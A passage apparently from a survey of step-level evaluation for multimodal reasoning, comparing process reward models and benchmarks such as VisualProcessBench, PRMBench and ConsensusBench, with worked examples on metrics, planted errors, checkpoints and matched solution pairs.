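One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to judge steps separately. The problem is to arrange the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 into two numbers with the largest possible sum. The solution proposes putting the largest digits in the tens places, then chooses 54 and 32 and adds them to get 86. The annotators rightly marked the addition correct and the choice of numbers incorrect. But they also marked the proposal incorrect, although following it properly gives 52 + 43 = 95, the largest possible sum. They may have judged the proposal by how the solution carried it out. A reward model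 that marked the proposal correct would be penalized, even though that judgment is defensible.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and micro-F1

Leaving out the neutral steps, 68.3% of the labelled steps are correct, so a scorer that calls every step correct is right 68.3% of the time without finding a single error. Wang and colleagues use macro-F1 to avoid rewarding this. For each class of step, correct or incorrect,

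F1 = 2h / (2h + w)

where h is the number of steps in that class that the scorer judged rightly and w is its total number of wrong verdicts. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The scorer that accepts everything gets 0.81 for correct steps and 0 for incorrect ones, an average of about 41%.

The table compares five imaginary scorers on the benchmark's mix of steps.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
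|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 68.3% | 40.6% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Accepts 68.3% of steps at random | 68.3% | 31.7% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Lenient | 74% | 50% | 66.4% | 61.8% |
| Strict | 56% | 75% | 62.0% | 61.2% |

By accuracy, accepting everything beats all the others. By macro-F1 it comes last, and the lenient and strict scorers are almost level.

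Some real models behave like the first row. InternVL2.5-8B, prompted as a judge, had an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 48.0. If those scores were computed over all steps pooled together, its accuracy was about 64%, but it caught only about one in seven wrong steps.

The choice of metric changes the meaning of a result in the ViLBench paper. Tu and colleagues report "accuracy" scores on VisualProcessBench of 68.8 for their own ViLPRM and 66.5 for VisualPRM, the reward model that Wang's team released with the benchmark. VisualPRM's macro-F1 in its original paper is 62.0. If 66.5 really is an accuracy, it is compatible with the macro-F1 of 62.0, since the lenient scorer in the table has almost exactly that combination. If so, ViLPRM scores only half a point higher than accepting every step would, and VisualPRM scores lower. Both PRMs may still catch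 many wrong steps, but their accuracies can't show whether they do.

"Micro-F1" causes more confusion. It pools the two classes before applying the formula, so each wrong verdict counts twice, once as a missed step of one class and once as a false member of the other. With h now covering both classes, the score is 2h / (2h + 2w), which equals accuracy. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a micro-averaged F1 as its overall score, as does *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gives 62.23 for its model, BayesianPRM.

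| Source | Score for each suite | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Macro-F1 | "Micro average" of the suite scores |
| *Grounding the Score* | Macro-F1 | Described as a macro-average across suites |
| Li and colleagues | Macro-F1 | Micro-averaged F1 |
| Qiao and colleagues | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 over all non-neutral steps |

Taken literally, BayesianPRM's overall score of 62.23 is an accuracy, six points below what accepting every step would achieve. It is also close to the model's macro-F1 on each suite, so it could be an average of those scores. Both readings remain possible because accuracy and macro-F1 can be nearly equal, as they are for the strict scorer in the earlier table. Scores for individual suites are therefore safer to compare across papers than overall scores.

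The probability cutoff for calling a step correct also matters. *Grounding the Score* uses 0.5, and Qiao and colleagues use 0.8. Raising the cutoff makes a scorer stricter without improving its ability to tell good steps from bad.

### VisualPRM and the choice of solutions

Wang's team trained VisualPRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, on hard Monte Carlo labels, with 16 continuations sampled from each step of about 400,000 solutions. Requiring more continuations to succeed before a step was labeled "correct" made the PRM worse, as Zhang and colleagues had found with text. Raising the threshold to a quarter of the continuations lowered the PRM's macro-F1 from 62.0 to 60.2 and its average best-of-8 accuracy from 41.1% to 40.0%.

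The paper also has one of the cleaner comparisons of outcome and process supervision. The researchers trained an ORM on almost the same data, but joined the steps of each solution and replaced the step labels with a single label. They then used both models to choose among solutions to questions from seven suites. The table gives average final-answer accuracy.

| Solver | Candidates | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
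|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 8 | 38.8% | 39.7% | 41.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 128 | 40.9% | 39.7% | 44.0% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 8 | 33.2% | 35.8% | 37.5% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 128 | 35.5% | 38.2% | 40.4% |

Final-answer accuracy did separate the two kinds of supervision here, and for both solvers the gap was wider with 128 candidates than with 8. Tu's team had found almost no difference on similar suites, but they compared two ways of using scores from untrained judges. The PRM here learned from step labels and also averaged scores over the whole solution, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Nobody read the chosen solutions to check whether the PRM's had sounder reasoning.

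The same team's scorers rank in the same order on step labels and on selection, provided that the step scores are averaged.

| Scorer | Macro-F1 on steps | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, prompted | 48.0 | 33.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B, prompted | 52.6 | 34.2% |
| PRM trained on whether a step raises the chance of success | 55.0 | 37.4% |
| PRM trained only up to the first error | 61.6 | 40.6% |
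| VisualPRM, trained on all steps | 62.0 | 41.1% |

Random choice scored 33.0%, so the prompted models were hardly choosing at all. Wang and colleagues found that they gave most solutions similar scores.

The aggregation rule affects selection but not macro-F1. When VisualPRM scored solutions by their highest step score instead of the average, its accuracy fell to 35.9%, which is lower than the PRM with a macro-F1 of 55.0 scored under any rule. Errors are less common in the first three steps, and most solutions have an early step that scores close to 1, so the maximum barely distinguishes between solutions. Averaging every step also includes the scores of neutral steps, which don't count towards macro-F1.

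### MPBench's three tasks

*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on three uses of step scores. Its 9,745 items come from M³CoT, a collection of science, mathematics and commonsense questions with images and worked solutions.

- In the step task, a judge looks for errors that GPT-4o has inserted into a reference solution. One version asks for the first error and another for all of them.
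- In the selection task, a judge scores five candidate solutions. One is the reference solution and the others come from LLaVA, Qwen, GPT-4o and Gemini.
- In the search task, a judge sees an unfinished solution and chooses between two possible next steps. GPT-4o wrote the correct alternatives to the wrong steps.

The researchers removed badly formatted items, then used GPT-4 to filter out unreasonable ones and Gemini to filter out those in which the correct and incorrect steps were too easy to tell apart. Three annotators then checked 300 of the inserted errors and agreed more than 95% of the time.

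For steps, MPBench reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. For search, it reports F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for random choice and 1 for perfect choice. Each search item has one good step and one bad one, so a judge that picks the good step in a fraction *a* of items has an F1 of *a* and an MCC of 2a − 1. GPT-4o's F1 of 84.7 and MCC of 69.5, for example, are the same result on two scales.

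The table shows five of the thirteen rows in the published results. "Weighted vote" adds together the scores of candidates with the same answer.

| Judge | Steps (average) | Best of five | Weighted vote | Search F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 29.6 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.1 | 85.2 | 50.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45.0 | 81.6 | 69.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4 | 82.2 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
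| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 85.3 | 62.2 | 84.7 |

Qwen2-VL-7B did slightly worse than random at finding wrong steps, yet almost matched GPT-4o at picking the best of five solutions. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between scores on the two tasks is about 0.44, which could be due to chance with so few models. Leaving out Qwen2-VL-7B raises it to about 0.74.

The reference solution may explain this outlier. It is always among the five candidates and always right, and its style probably differs from that of the four model-written solutions. A judge that preferred its style would do very well without checking any steps. That preference matters less under the weighted vote, because several wrong candidates with the same answer can together outscore the reference solution. Qwen2-VL-7B drops from 85.2 to 50.6 under this rule. Repeating the test without the reference solution would show whether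 this explanation is right.

GPT-4o's large lead in the search task may also be misleading, because GPT-4o itself wrote the correct steps that the judges had to recognise. It had no such lead in the step task, for which it had written the errors.

VLRMBench, a 2025 benchmark by Ruan and colleagues, is broader still and tests judgments of steps and outcomes, as well as written critiques. *Grounding the Score* describes it as going beyond step verification but leaves testing on it for later work.

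### Misread images

*Grounding the Score* examines how often wrong steps in VisualProcessBench come from misreading the image and how often from bad reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each incorrect step one of five causes: misreading the image, faulty logic, miscalculation, wrong knowledge or missing detail. People then reviewed some of its verdicts and corrected mistakes. Misreading the image was the dominant cause, and the paper divides these misreadings into wrong structures, wrong values and wrongly identified objects.

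Counting every incorrect step may exaggerate how often solvers misread images. Suppose the baker's 8 bags appear in a photograph and a solver counts 9, then writes 9 × 6 = 54, 54 − 20 = 34 and 34 ÷ 4 = 8.5. An annotator could mark several lines wrong because of that one miscount. VisualProcessBench has 2.7 incorrect steps per solution on average, so counting only the first mistake in each solution could give different proportions.

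The same researchers designed a method to catch misreadings, called explicit visual premise verification (EVPV). It works as follows:

1. The solver states the visual claim behind each step, such as "there are 8 bags", or says that the step doesn't depend on the image.
2. A second model, the extractor, lists facts about the image. It does this once per question, and every candidate solution shares the list.
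3. A program compares the claims with the facts and gives each claim a support score p between 0 and 1.
4. The geometric mean of these scores, r, measures how reliable the solution's visual claims are.
5. The program multiplies the reward for each step that depends on the image by a gate between 0 and 1.

The gate is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

Suppose the extractor finds 8 bags of 6 rolls and assigns each number 90% confidence. If the solver gives both numbers correctly, r is 0.9 and it keeps 98% of its reward. If it gives 5 bags, that claim has no support, so r falls to about 0.001 and the gate removes more than 99% of the reward for every visual step. But the program accepts numbers that differ by less than 15%, so an answer of 7 bags, which is off by 1/7 (14.3%), would pass as fully supported.

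Giving judges the extracted facts and applying the gate raised macro-F1 for all six general models tested, by amounts ranging from 0.7 points for GPT-4o mini to 6.9 for Qwen3-VL-235B. EVPV-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained for the same study, scored 67.5, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM. It scored 62.1 without the extracted facts and 59.8 with the facts shuffled, so accurate facts appear to account for most of its advantage.

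The larger gains more likely came from showing the judge the extracted facts than from the gate. The gate multiplies each step reward, which ranges from −1 to 1, by a positive number, so it can't change the reward's sign. If a step counted as correct whenever its reward was above zero, the gate would change no verdicts. Macro-F1 did vary between 66.7 and 67.5 as the researchers moved the gate's midpoint, so some other cutoff must have been involved, but the effect was still under a point.

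They also ran a control that Tu's experiment lacked, removing both the image and the facts, and the score fell to 48.2, about what guessing would give. The PRM's judgments therefore depend on information from the image and not only on the solution's text.

Querying the image again while checking a solution doesn't guarantee a better score. TIM-PRM does this with tools and scored 61.7, slightly below VisualPRM.

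EVPV-PRM was also better at selection on average, but not on every suite. The table compares it with VisualPRM on the four suites that appear in both tests. The selection columns use solutions from InternVL2.5-8B.

| Suite | VisualPRM, macro-F1 | EVPV-PRM, macro-F1 | VisualPRM, best-of-8 | EVPV-PRM, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 62.1 | 65.3 | 25.7% | 22.1% |
| MathVerse | 61.0 | 67.1 | 35.8% | 29.5% |
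| WeMath | 61.8 | 69.1 | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| MMMU | 58.5 | 68.9 | 60.2% | 67.8% |

EVPV-PRM judged steps better on all four suites, but its selections were less accurate on MathVision and MathVerse. The same reversal occurred with a 26-billion-parameter solver but not with a 38-billion-parameter one.

Different candidate pools could be responsible. VisualPRM's selection results exactly match those in its original paper, which suggests that the later researchers copied them instead of running VisualPRM again. EVPV also asks the solver to list visual claims, which could change the quality of its solutions in either direction. A fair comparison would have both PRMs choose from the same candidates.

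### BayesianPRM and the best current scores

Qiao and colleagues point out that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels can mispredict a solver's success rate for two reasons. Let r be the PRM's score for a step, q₁ the true success rate of the solver that produced the training labels, and q₂ the success rate of the solver now in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first term is the PRM's own error, and the second comes from the difference between the solvers. If a PRM gives 0.8 to a step from which the training solver succeeds 70% of the time and a weaker solver only 40%, the total error is 0.4, most of it from the change of solver.

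BayesianPRM addresses both terms with 20 small scoring heads on one model. A separate network gives more weight to the heads likely to predict success well for the given solution. To counter overestimation, the method then shifts weight towards lower-scoring heads. It multiplies each head's weight by e^(−r/0.05), where r is the head's score, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, two equally weighted heads with scores of 0.86 and 0.76 average 0.81. After the shift, the lower-scoring head has 88% of the weight and the combined score is 0.77.

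The researchers trained BayesianPRM and three other PRMs from the same 8-billion-parameter base model. BetaPRM predicts a range of success rates, DreamPRM gives some kinds of training data more weight, and the standard PRM does neither. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a PRM's prediction and the observed success rate, so lower is better. The last two columns show averages across four suites.

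| PRM | VisualProcessBench, overall | Brier score | Best-of-16, InternVL3-8B | Best-of-16, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesianPRM | 62.2 | 0.173 | 56.5% | 53.1% |
| BetaPRM | 60.8 | 0.225 | 55.7% | 52.4% |
| DreamPRM | 60.7 | 0.230 | 55.6% | 52.3% |
| Standard | 59.8 | 0.209 | 55.0% | 52.2% |

The ranking on VisualProcessBench matches the ranking by selection for both solvers. This is better evidence of agreement than the comparison between EVPV-PRM and VisualPRM, because the team trained all four PRMs from the same base model and ran the same tests on them. But the differences among the last three are often smaller than the variation between training runs, so only BayesianPRM's first place is reasonably secure. The Brier score ranks the standard PRM second instead of last, so a PRM that predicts success rates well doesn't necessarily choose well.

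BayesianPRM's lead on VisualProcessBench may partly come from the shared cutoff of 0.8. In the example with two heads, a step with a plain average of 0.81 would count as correct, but its adjusted score of 0.77 would make it incorrect. Lower scores lead a PRM to mark more steps incorrect, which is likely to help on this benchmark. Li and colleagues report that only 3.6% of steps in the training data these PRMs share are labelled incorrect, compared with 32% of the non-neutral steps in the benchmark. Choosing a separate cutoff for each PRM on other data would remove this advantage. But the cutoff can't explain the selection results. Without the shift towards lower scores, BayesianPRM's average best-of-16 accuracy on InternVL3-8B's solutions fell by about 0.8 points.

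BayesianPRM's scores on VisualProcessBench are not the highest. The table gives macro-F1 for each suite.

| Suite | VisualPRM | BayesianPRM | EVPV-PRM | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 62.1 | 61.6 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| MathVerse | 61.0 | 61.3 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| MMMU | 58.5 | 63.4 | 68.9 | 63.3 |
| DynaMath | 62.7 | 61.1 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| WeMath | 61.8 | 64.1 | 69.1 | 69.5 |

The best overall score in these papers is 68.6, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with EVPV's facts and gate. A scorer that accepted 78% of correct steps and caught 57% of incorrect ones would get about 67, so even the top scorers probably miss many errors. Newer general models may do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025.

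Small differences between papers mean little, because the prompt also affects a judge's score. GPT-4o mini scored 57.9 in Wang and colleagues' tests and 53.6 in *Grounding the Score*. That 4.3-point difference is larger than the range of scores across BayesianPRM and its three rivals.

More training data of the same kind may not raise scores much. Li and colleagues trained a PRM on subsets of 565,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels and found that performance soon levelled off as they added randomly chosen solutions. They then selected solutions that contained both correct and incorrect steps, and in which the steps labelled correct had led to the right answer in many continuations. A PRM trained on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, matched one trained on the full set on VisualProcessBench. They argue that noisy labels limit these PRMs more than a shortage of examples does.

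### Old questions and untrained solvers

The questions in VisualProcessBench were public before the benchmark existed, so a scorer may have been trained on them. A scorer that had memorized the reference answer could judge the final step, and perhaps some earlier ones, without evaluating the reasoning. Testing scorers on new questions would show how much this affects their results.

The solutions are dated too. They were all generated by models from 2024, and the typical solution has fewer than 15 steps. Models that reason at much greater length may reject an idea and start again, and annotators would need a rule for wrong steps that the model later withdrew. A PRM that does well on the existing solutions may not recognise the mistakes of newer models.

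Wang and colleagues, Qiao and colleagues, and *Grounding the Score* all left the solver unchanged, so their results don't show whether better step detection produces better solvers. If a PRM overrates confident descriptions of things that aren't in the picture, a solver trained on its scores could learn to write such descriptions. These steps may be rare in the benchmark's 2,866 solutions because the four models that wrote the solutions weren't trained on that PRM's scores.

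## Building test items with planted errors, checkpoints and interventions

VisualProcessBench includes only the mistakes that its four solvers happened to make. To test for a particular kind of mistake, researchers can write it into a correct solution, so they also know where it is. They can also list intermediate results that a solution should reach, or change something partway through a solution and see whether the answer changes.

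### Planted errors

*PRMBench* starts from PRM800K solutions in which people had marked every step correct. GPT-4o rewrote these solutions to contain specified types of error, and another model wrote 165 alternative solutions without errors. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 labelled steps. Solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

Its main score combines the F1 for correct steps with the F1 for wrong steps, and random verdicts score about 50. The table groups its nine categories into four.

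| Type of item | Items | PRMs' average score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant or circular steps | 1,516 | 51.7 | 81.0 |
| False statements, contradictions or rules that don't apply | 3,029 | 60.0 | 84.3 |
| Missing conditions or subtly altered statements | 1,506 | 57.0 | 81.9 |
| Alternative solutions without errors | 165 | 95.3 | 96.2 |

The high scores in the last row are weak evidence of skill, because a scorer that accepts every step does well on error-free solutions. MetaMath-7B, a small model prompted as a judge, scored 98.0 on these items and 49.7 overall. The low scores in the first row are also ambiguous. A redundant step can be true, so a PRM trained only to recognise correct steps may correctly accept it.

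Li, Yu and colleagues took a similar approach in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (2025) but organised errors by the kind of reasoning they affect. They divided reasoning into six patterns, such as breaking a problem into parts, deducing a conclusion and checking earlier work, and defined 20 types of error within them. A fine-tuned model wrote solutions structured by these patterns. The researchers kept solutions with correct answers in which GPT-4o found no wrong steps, then had GPT-4o plant one type of error in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected unconvincing or misclassified errors, which left 2,995 solutions.

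Both teams found that many scorers lean heavily towards one verdict.

| Scorer | PRMBench: correct steps accepted | PRMBench: wrong steps caught | Socratic-PRMBench: correct steps accepted | Socratic-PRMBench: wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% | 22.7% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 83.0% | 57.5% |

PRMBench concludes that PRMs often favour positive labels. ReasonEval does, but Skywork strongly favours negative ones. The cutoff between "correct" and "wrong" may cause some of this bias. Skywork-PRM-7B scores 65.1 in PRMBench's main results but 36.2 in its bias analysis, and a change of cutoff could explain a difference that large.

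The choice of benchmark also changes the ranking. Both teams tested the same six PRMs, and the rank correlation between the two benchmarks' overall scores is about 0.03. Math-Shepherd's PRM came last of the six on PRMBench and second on Socratic-PRMBench. Using Skywork's lower PRMBench score raises the correlation to 0.6, so one model's uncertain result accounts for much of the disagreement. Six models are too few to determine how well the benchmarks agree.

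Li and colleagues found that models were worse at detecting errors in restating a problem than errors in combining results. But the restatement errors first appear at step 1.5 on average, and the errors in combining results at step 7.2. PRMBench found that some PRMs detect errors better when the errors come later in a solution, so position may explain part of the difference between the two types. Planting each type of error at several positions would separate the effect of type from the effect of position.

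### How reliable the planted labels are

Five volunteers checked a tenth of PRMBench and judged more than 92% of the alterations reasonable. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, up to about 500 items could have a faulty alteration.

One of PRMBench's examples shows how hard the labelling can be. The problem is to compute a product of four terms containing cosines. The solution correctly reduces it to a product of squared sines, then starts using the formula for a *sum* of sines. It eventually states that this doesn't help and gives the correct answer, 1/8, without deriving it.

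The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong. However, step 9 only states the formula for a sum of sines, which is true, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false equation is in step 12, which gives √2 for an expression equal to about 1.31. An experimental Gemini 2.0 model disagreed with the labels on six of the 16 steps, and three of these were true statements it had accepted. It had also accepted the false equation, so its low score was partly deserved.

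This example is also useful because the altered solution still reaches the right answer. Planted errors often change the answer, and a strong judge can then detect that something is wrong by solving the problem itself. On Socratic-PRMBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.9 on solutions that drew a wrong final conclusion from sound intermediate results, but only 56.9 on solutions that brought an unnecessary result into the final conclusion, an error that need not change the answer.

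### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A model asked to plant an error may choose one that is easy to describe and to locate in a single step. Errors that models make unprompted can be vaguer. In the human audits, for example, annotators disagreed about missing justifications. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) combined planted and unplanted errors in five datasets, which specialists checked.

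| Dataset | Source of the flaws | Who checked them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | GPT-4 altered expert solutions in mathematics, science and finance | The researchers | 95 questions |
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's own mistakes on medical exam questions | Two clinicians per question | 319 questions |
| CELS | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | Two or three specialists per sentence | 452 arguments |
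| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4 drafted arguments for wrong answers, and experts made most of them subtler | Scientists, most with doctorates | 191 questions |
| Python650 | GPT-4 planted bugs in half the programs and wrote explanations of all of them | Two programmers per program | 648 programs |

The researchers acknowledge that planting flaws "inevitably involves some degree of artificiality". We can't tell from their datasets how much this matters, because the planted and unplanted errors come from different subjects. A direct test would be to plant errors in a solver's sound solutions, collect the same solver's own errors on similar problems, and check whether reward models rank in the same order on both sets.

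Using specialists doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In CELS, 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%) had an objection from only one reviewer. The researchers marked these sentences as ambiguous and left them out of the scoring. This makes the labels more reliable but removes cases where a reasonable judge might be unsure.

The results also suggest that errors in an argument are especially hard to identify when its conclusion is right. In one Python650 task, a model or person reads an argument about whether a program works and has to explain what is wrong with it. Human experts gave the same explanation as the reference annotator 59.6% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, and 26.4% of the time when it reached the right verdict for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues found that people and models often missed subtle errors in the second kind of argument, though the low human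 agreement may also mean that some arguments had several possible faults.

### Requiring a repair

A judge can locate the wrong step without understanding what is wrong with it. The evaluation of SCRIT, a method for training models to criticise solutions, therefore uses a stricter version of ProcessBench's scoring rule that requires the judge to correct the error as well as find it.

Suppose a critic locates the first error in 60% of erroneous solutions and accepts 80% of fully correct ones. Its F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.69. If success also requires repairing the error, and the critic repairs only four-fifths of the errors it locates, its success rate on erroneous solutions falls to 48% and its F1 to 0.60.

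The method for judging a repair matters most when a flawed solution still reaches the correct answer. In solution B of the baker's problem, a critic could replace "8 × 6 = 46" with "8 × 6 = 47" and leave the rest unchanged. The final answer would still be 7, so a final-answer check would accept the repair. A person or program has to check the repaired line itself.

The stricter rule, however, gives no credit to a critic that recognises a false step but can't work out the right one, even though its warning would be useful to a developer or a reader. Reporting detection and repair separately would avoid this.

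### Checkpoints from correct solutions

In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) check whether a solution reaches certain intermediate results, instead of looking for errors. They collected up to five correct solutions to each problem from different models and dropped problems with fewer than three. GPT-5.2 then extracted the results that appeared consistently across the solutions, such as an equation or the value of a quantity. The researchers call these consensus nodes. The benchmark has 1,707 test problems, with an average of 4.9 nodes each, and 3,870 training problems.

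A program searches each new solution for the nodes after standardising the notation. The main measure is

node coverage = number of nodes found in the solution / number of nodes listed for the problem

A second measure, tokens per node, divides the solution's length by the number of nodes found.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Node coverage | Tokens per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.1% | 86.3% | 173 |
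| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 95.0% | 73.6% | 144 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 93.3% | 67.9% | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 80.1% | 299 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-pro have almost equal accuracy, but their coverage differs by 12.7 points. Yan and colleagues infer from such gaps that the models' reasoning could improve substantially, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-5.2 extracted the nodes and wrote some of the solutions they came from, so the list of nodes may match how it solves problems, while DeepSeek-V4-pro took no part in building the benchmark. MiniMax-M2 also contributed solutions, but it writes very briefly and may leave out results it could have stated.

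The researchers designed the nodes to allow several routes to an answer, but this works only if every valid route passes through them. Suppose the nodes for the baker's problem are 48 rolls baked and 28 rolls left. The earlier solution that shares out the baked and the sold rolls separately, ending in 12 − 5 = 7, is sound but never reaches 28, so it covers half the nodes. If the program matches only the numbers, Solution B also covers half, because it contains 28 but has 46 in place of 48. A false statement lowers coverage only if it replaces a node, so a solution that reaches every node gets full marks even if it also contains errors.

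Rare routes are also likely to be missing when GPT-5.2 extracts the nodes. If one in ten correct solutions takes a different route, a set of five independent solutions will omit that route 59% of the time.

People who extracted nodes themselves agreed with the automatic ones 62.2% of the time, but the automatic lists included 90.5% of the nodes people chose. Yan and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to people listing fewer, broader steps. These results support the claim that the nodes are meaningful, but they don't show that a sound solution has to contain them.

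The nodes can also serve as a training reward. The table shows the results of training a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards for final answers, node coverage or an equal mixture of the two.

| Reward | GSM8K accuracy | ConsensusBench accuracy | Node coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 92.3% | 84.1% | 77.4% |
| Equal mixture | 92.8% | 84.9% | 78.4% |
| Node coverage only | 67.1% | 65.0% | 79.8% |

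Training on coverage alone gave the highest coverage and by far the lowest accuracy. Compared with training on final answers, it raised coverage by 2.4 points and lowered accuracy by 19.1 points. A developer who looked only at coverage, the process measure, would choose the least accurate of the three models. The researchers describe their reward as closer to an outcome reward applied to intermediate results than to a conventional process reward, so this isn't a test of step labels.

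### Checkpoints as questions about an image

In *V-REX* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025), each checkpoint is a question. Five annotators with doctoral-level training wrote chains of sub-questions leading to a final question about an image, and checked one another's chains twice. The benchmark contains 702 chains with 2,504 questions in all.

Each chain supports two tests. In the planning test, a model chooses which sub-question to ask next and then receives the correct answer to it. To decide who caused a traffic accident, for example, it should ask about the condition of the two vehicles and not how many vehicles there are. GPT-5 generated the unhelpful alternatives. In the following test, the model receives the annotators' sub-questions in order and chooses an answer to each. For a chain of T questions, both scores are

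number of correct choices before the final question / (T − 1)

Multiple-choice scoring makes the steps easy to grade without a judge model, but it restricts the model to the annotators' route. A model that would have solved the problem through a different sub-question can't propose it. The planning score therefore measures whether a model recognises a useful question, which may be easier than thinking of one. If one of GPT-5's alternatives were useful, choosing it would still count as a mistake.

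Some models answered the final question less accurately with the chain of intermediate steps than without it. Fan and colleagues suggest that the steps can distract a model, and that the annotators' steps may not suit the way the model searches an image.

The researchers also measured how often models recovered from a wrong step. GPT-5 still got the final question right 53.6% of the time after at least one wrong answer to a sub-question, and 84.3% of the time after at least one poor choice of sub-question. Recovery is easier in the planning test because the model keeps receiving true information. Some recoveries may be lucky guesses, since the model chooses its final answer from a list.

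Across models, final-answer accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the following score and 0.86 with the planning score. Final answers can therefore be a good guide to step-level ability when the models range from one billion parameters to GPT-5, but the recovery figures show why they are a poor guide to the steps of any particular solution.

### Changing an intermediate image

A correct checkpoint may still have no influence on the answer. Some vision-language models can mark up or crop an image while they work, and *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the images they produce this way. The researchers collected 1,200 problems in 12 categories. To remove problems that didn't require the picture, they gave a model a detailed caption instead, let it try each problem five times, and dropped those it solved at least three times.

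Four models attempted every problem under four conditions:

- The model reasoned in text about the original image.
- It planned edits to the image, such as highlighting an object, but no program carried them out.
- A separate program made the edits and returned the edited image.
- The model received a plausible but corrupted image in place of the edited one.

The table averages the published accuracies for each category over the four models and separates the two categories of 3D scenes from the other ten.

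| Condition | 3D scenes (200 problems) | Other problems (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Text reasoning | 63.4% | 44.1% |
| Planned edits only | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| Edited image returned | 63.6% | 41.3% |
| Corrupted image returned | 50.0% | 41.1% |

In 3D scenes, replacing the edited image with a corrupted one lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. The drop was 19.5 points for OpenAI's o3 and 5 for GPT-5.5. On the other problems, the average drop was about a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

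The models clearly used the returned images in 3D scenes, but the edited images were hardly more useful than text reasoning alone. An intervention can show that a model depends on an intermediate state without showing that the state helps. GPT-5.5 was 5.6 points less accurate overall with edited images than with text reasoning.

The small effect on the other problems doesn't prove that models ignored the images. They may have noticed the corruption and gone back to the original, or the corrupted part may not have mattered. The edited images may also have been wrong already, so corrupting them further made little difference. Yan and colleagues found that models usually asked for relevant edits, and that the main weakness was the program's failure to carry them out faithfully.

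### A matched pair about a photograph

Combining these methods could produce an item in which only the reasoning differs. Suppose a photograph shows 14 bags, each labeled "12 rolls". The baker sells 59 rolls, and the question is how many are left.

- Solution D: There are 14 bags. Each holds 12 rolls. 14 × 12 = 168 rolls. 168 − 59 = 109 rolls left.
- Solution E: There are 13 bags. Each holds 12 rolls. 13 × 12 = 168 rolls. 168 − 59 = 109 rolls left.

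Solution E miscounts the bags, then multiplies 13 × 12 incorrectly (the product is 156), and the second error cancels the first. Both solutions give the correct answer, 109. For the table, we assume that each scorer works perfectly and judges each line independently of the others, giving 1 to a correct line and 0 to a wrong one.

| Evaluation | Solution D | Solution E |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Right | Right |
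| Last-step score | 1 | 1 |
| Step scores | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Mean of the step scores | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Minimum or product | 1 | 0 |
| First error | None | Line 1 |

In a best-of-two test on this pair, every selector would score 100% on final-answer accuracy, even one that always chose solution E. Comparing which solution each selector prefers would tell them apart.

A judge that never looks at the photograph could still prefer solution D, because it can detect that 13 × 12 isn't 168. Another flawed solution closes this loophole:

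- Solution F: There are 12 bags. Each holds 14 rolls. 12 × 14 = 168 rolls. 168 − 59 = 109 rolls left.

Its first two lines misread the photograph, but the arithmetic is correct. A reader can't tell from the text alone which of D and F is sound. A second photograph, with 12 bags of 14 rolls, would reverse their labels without changing the question or its answer. A judge that ignores the images has to give each solution the same score with either photograph, so it can't prefer the sound solution in both cases. This applies the idea behind the balanced image pairs of Goyal's team to the steps instead of the answer.

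A set of such pairs wouldn't need to be large. A scorer choosing at random would pick the sound solution half the time. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a scorer that chose correctly 60% of the time would be two standard errors above chance. Every matched pair provides evidence about the reasoning. An ordinary best-of-N test provides no such evidence when every solution in the pool reaches the right answer.

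### Rules for building items

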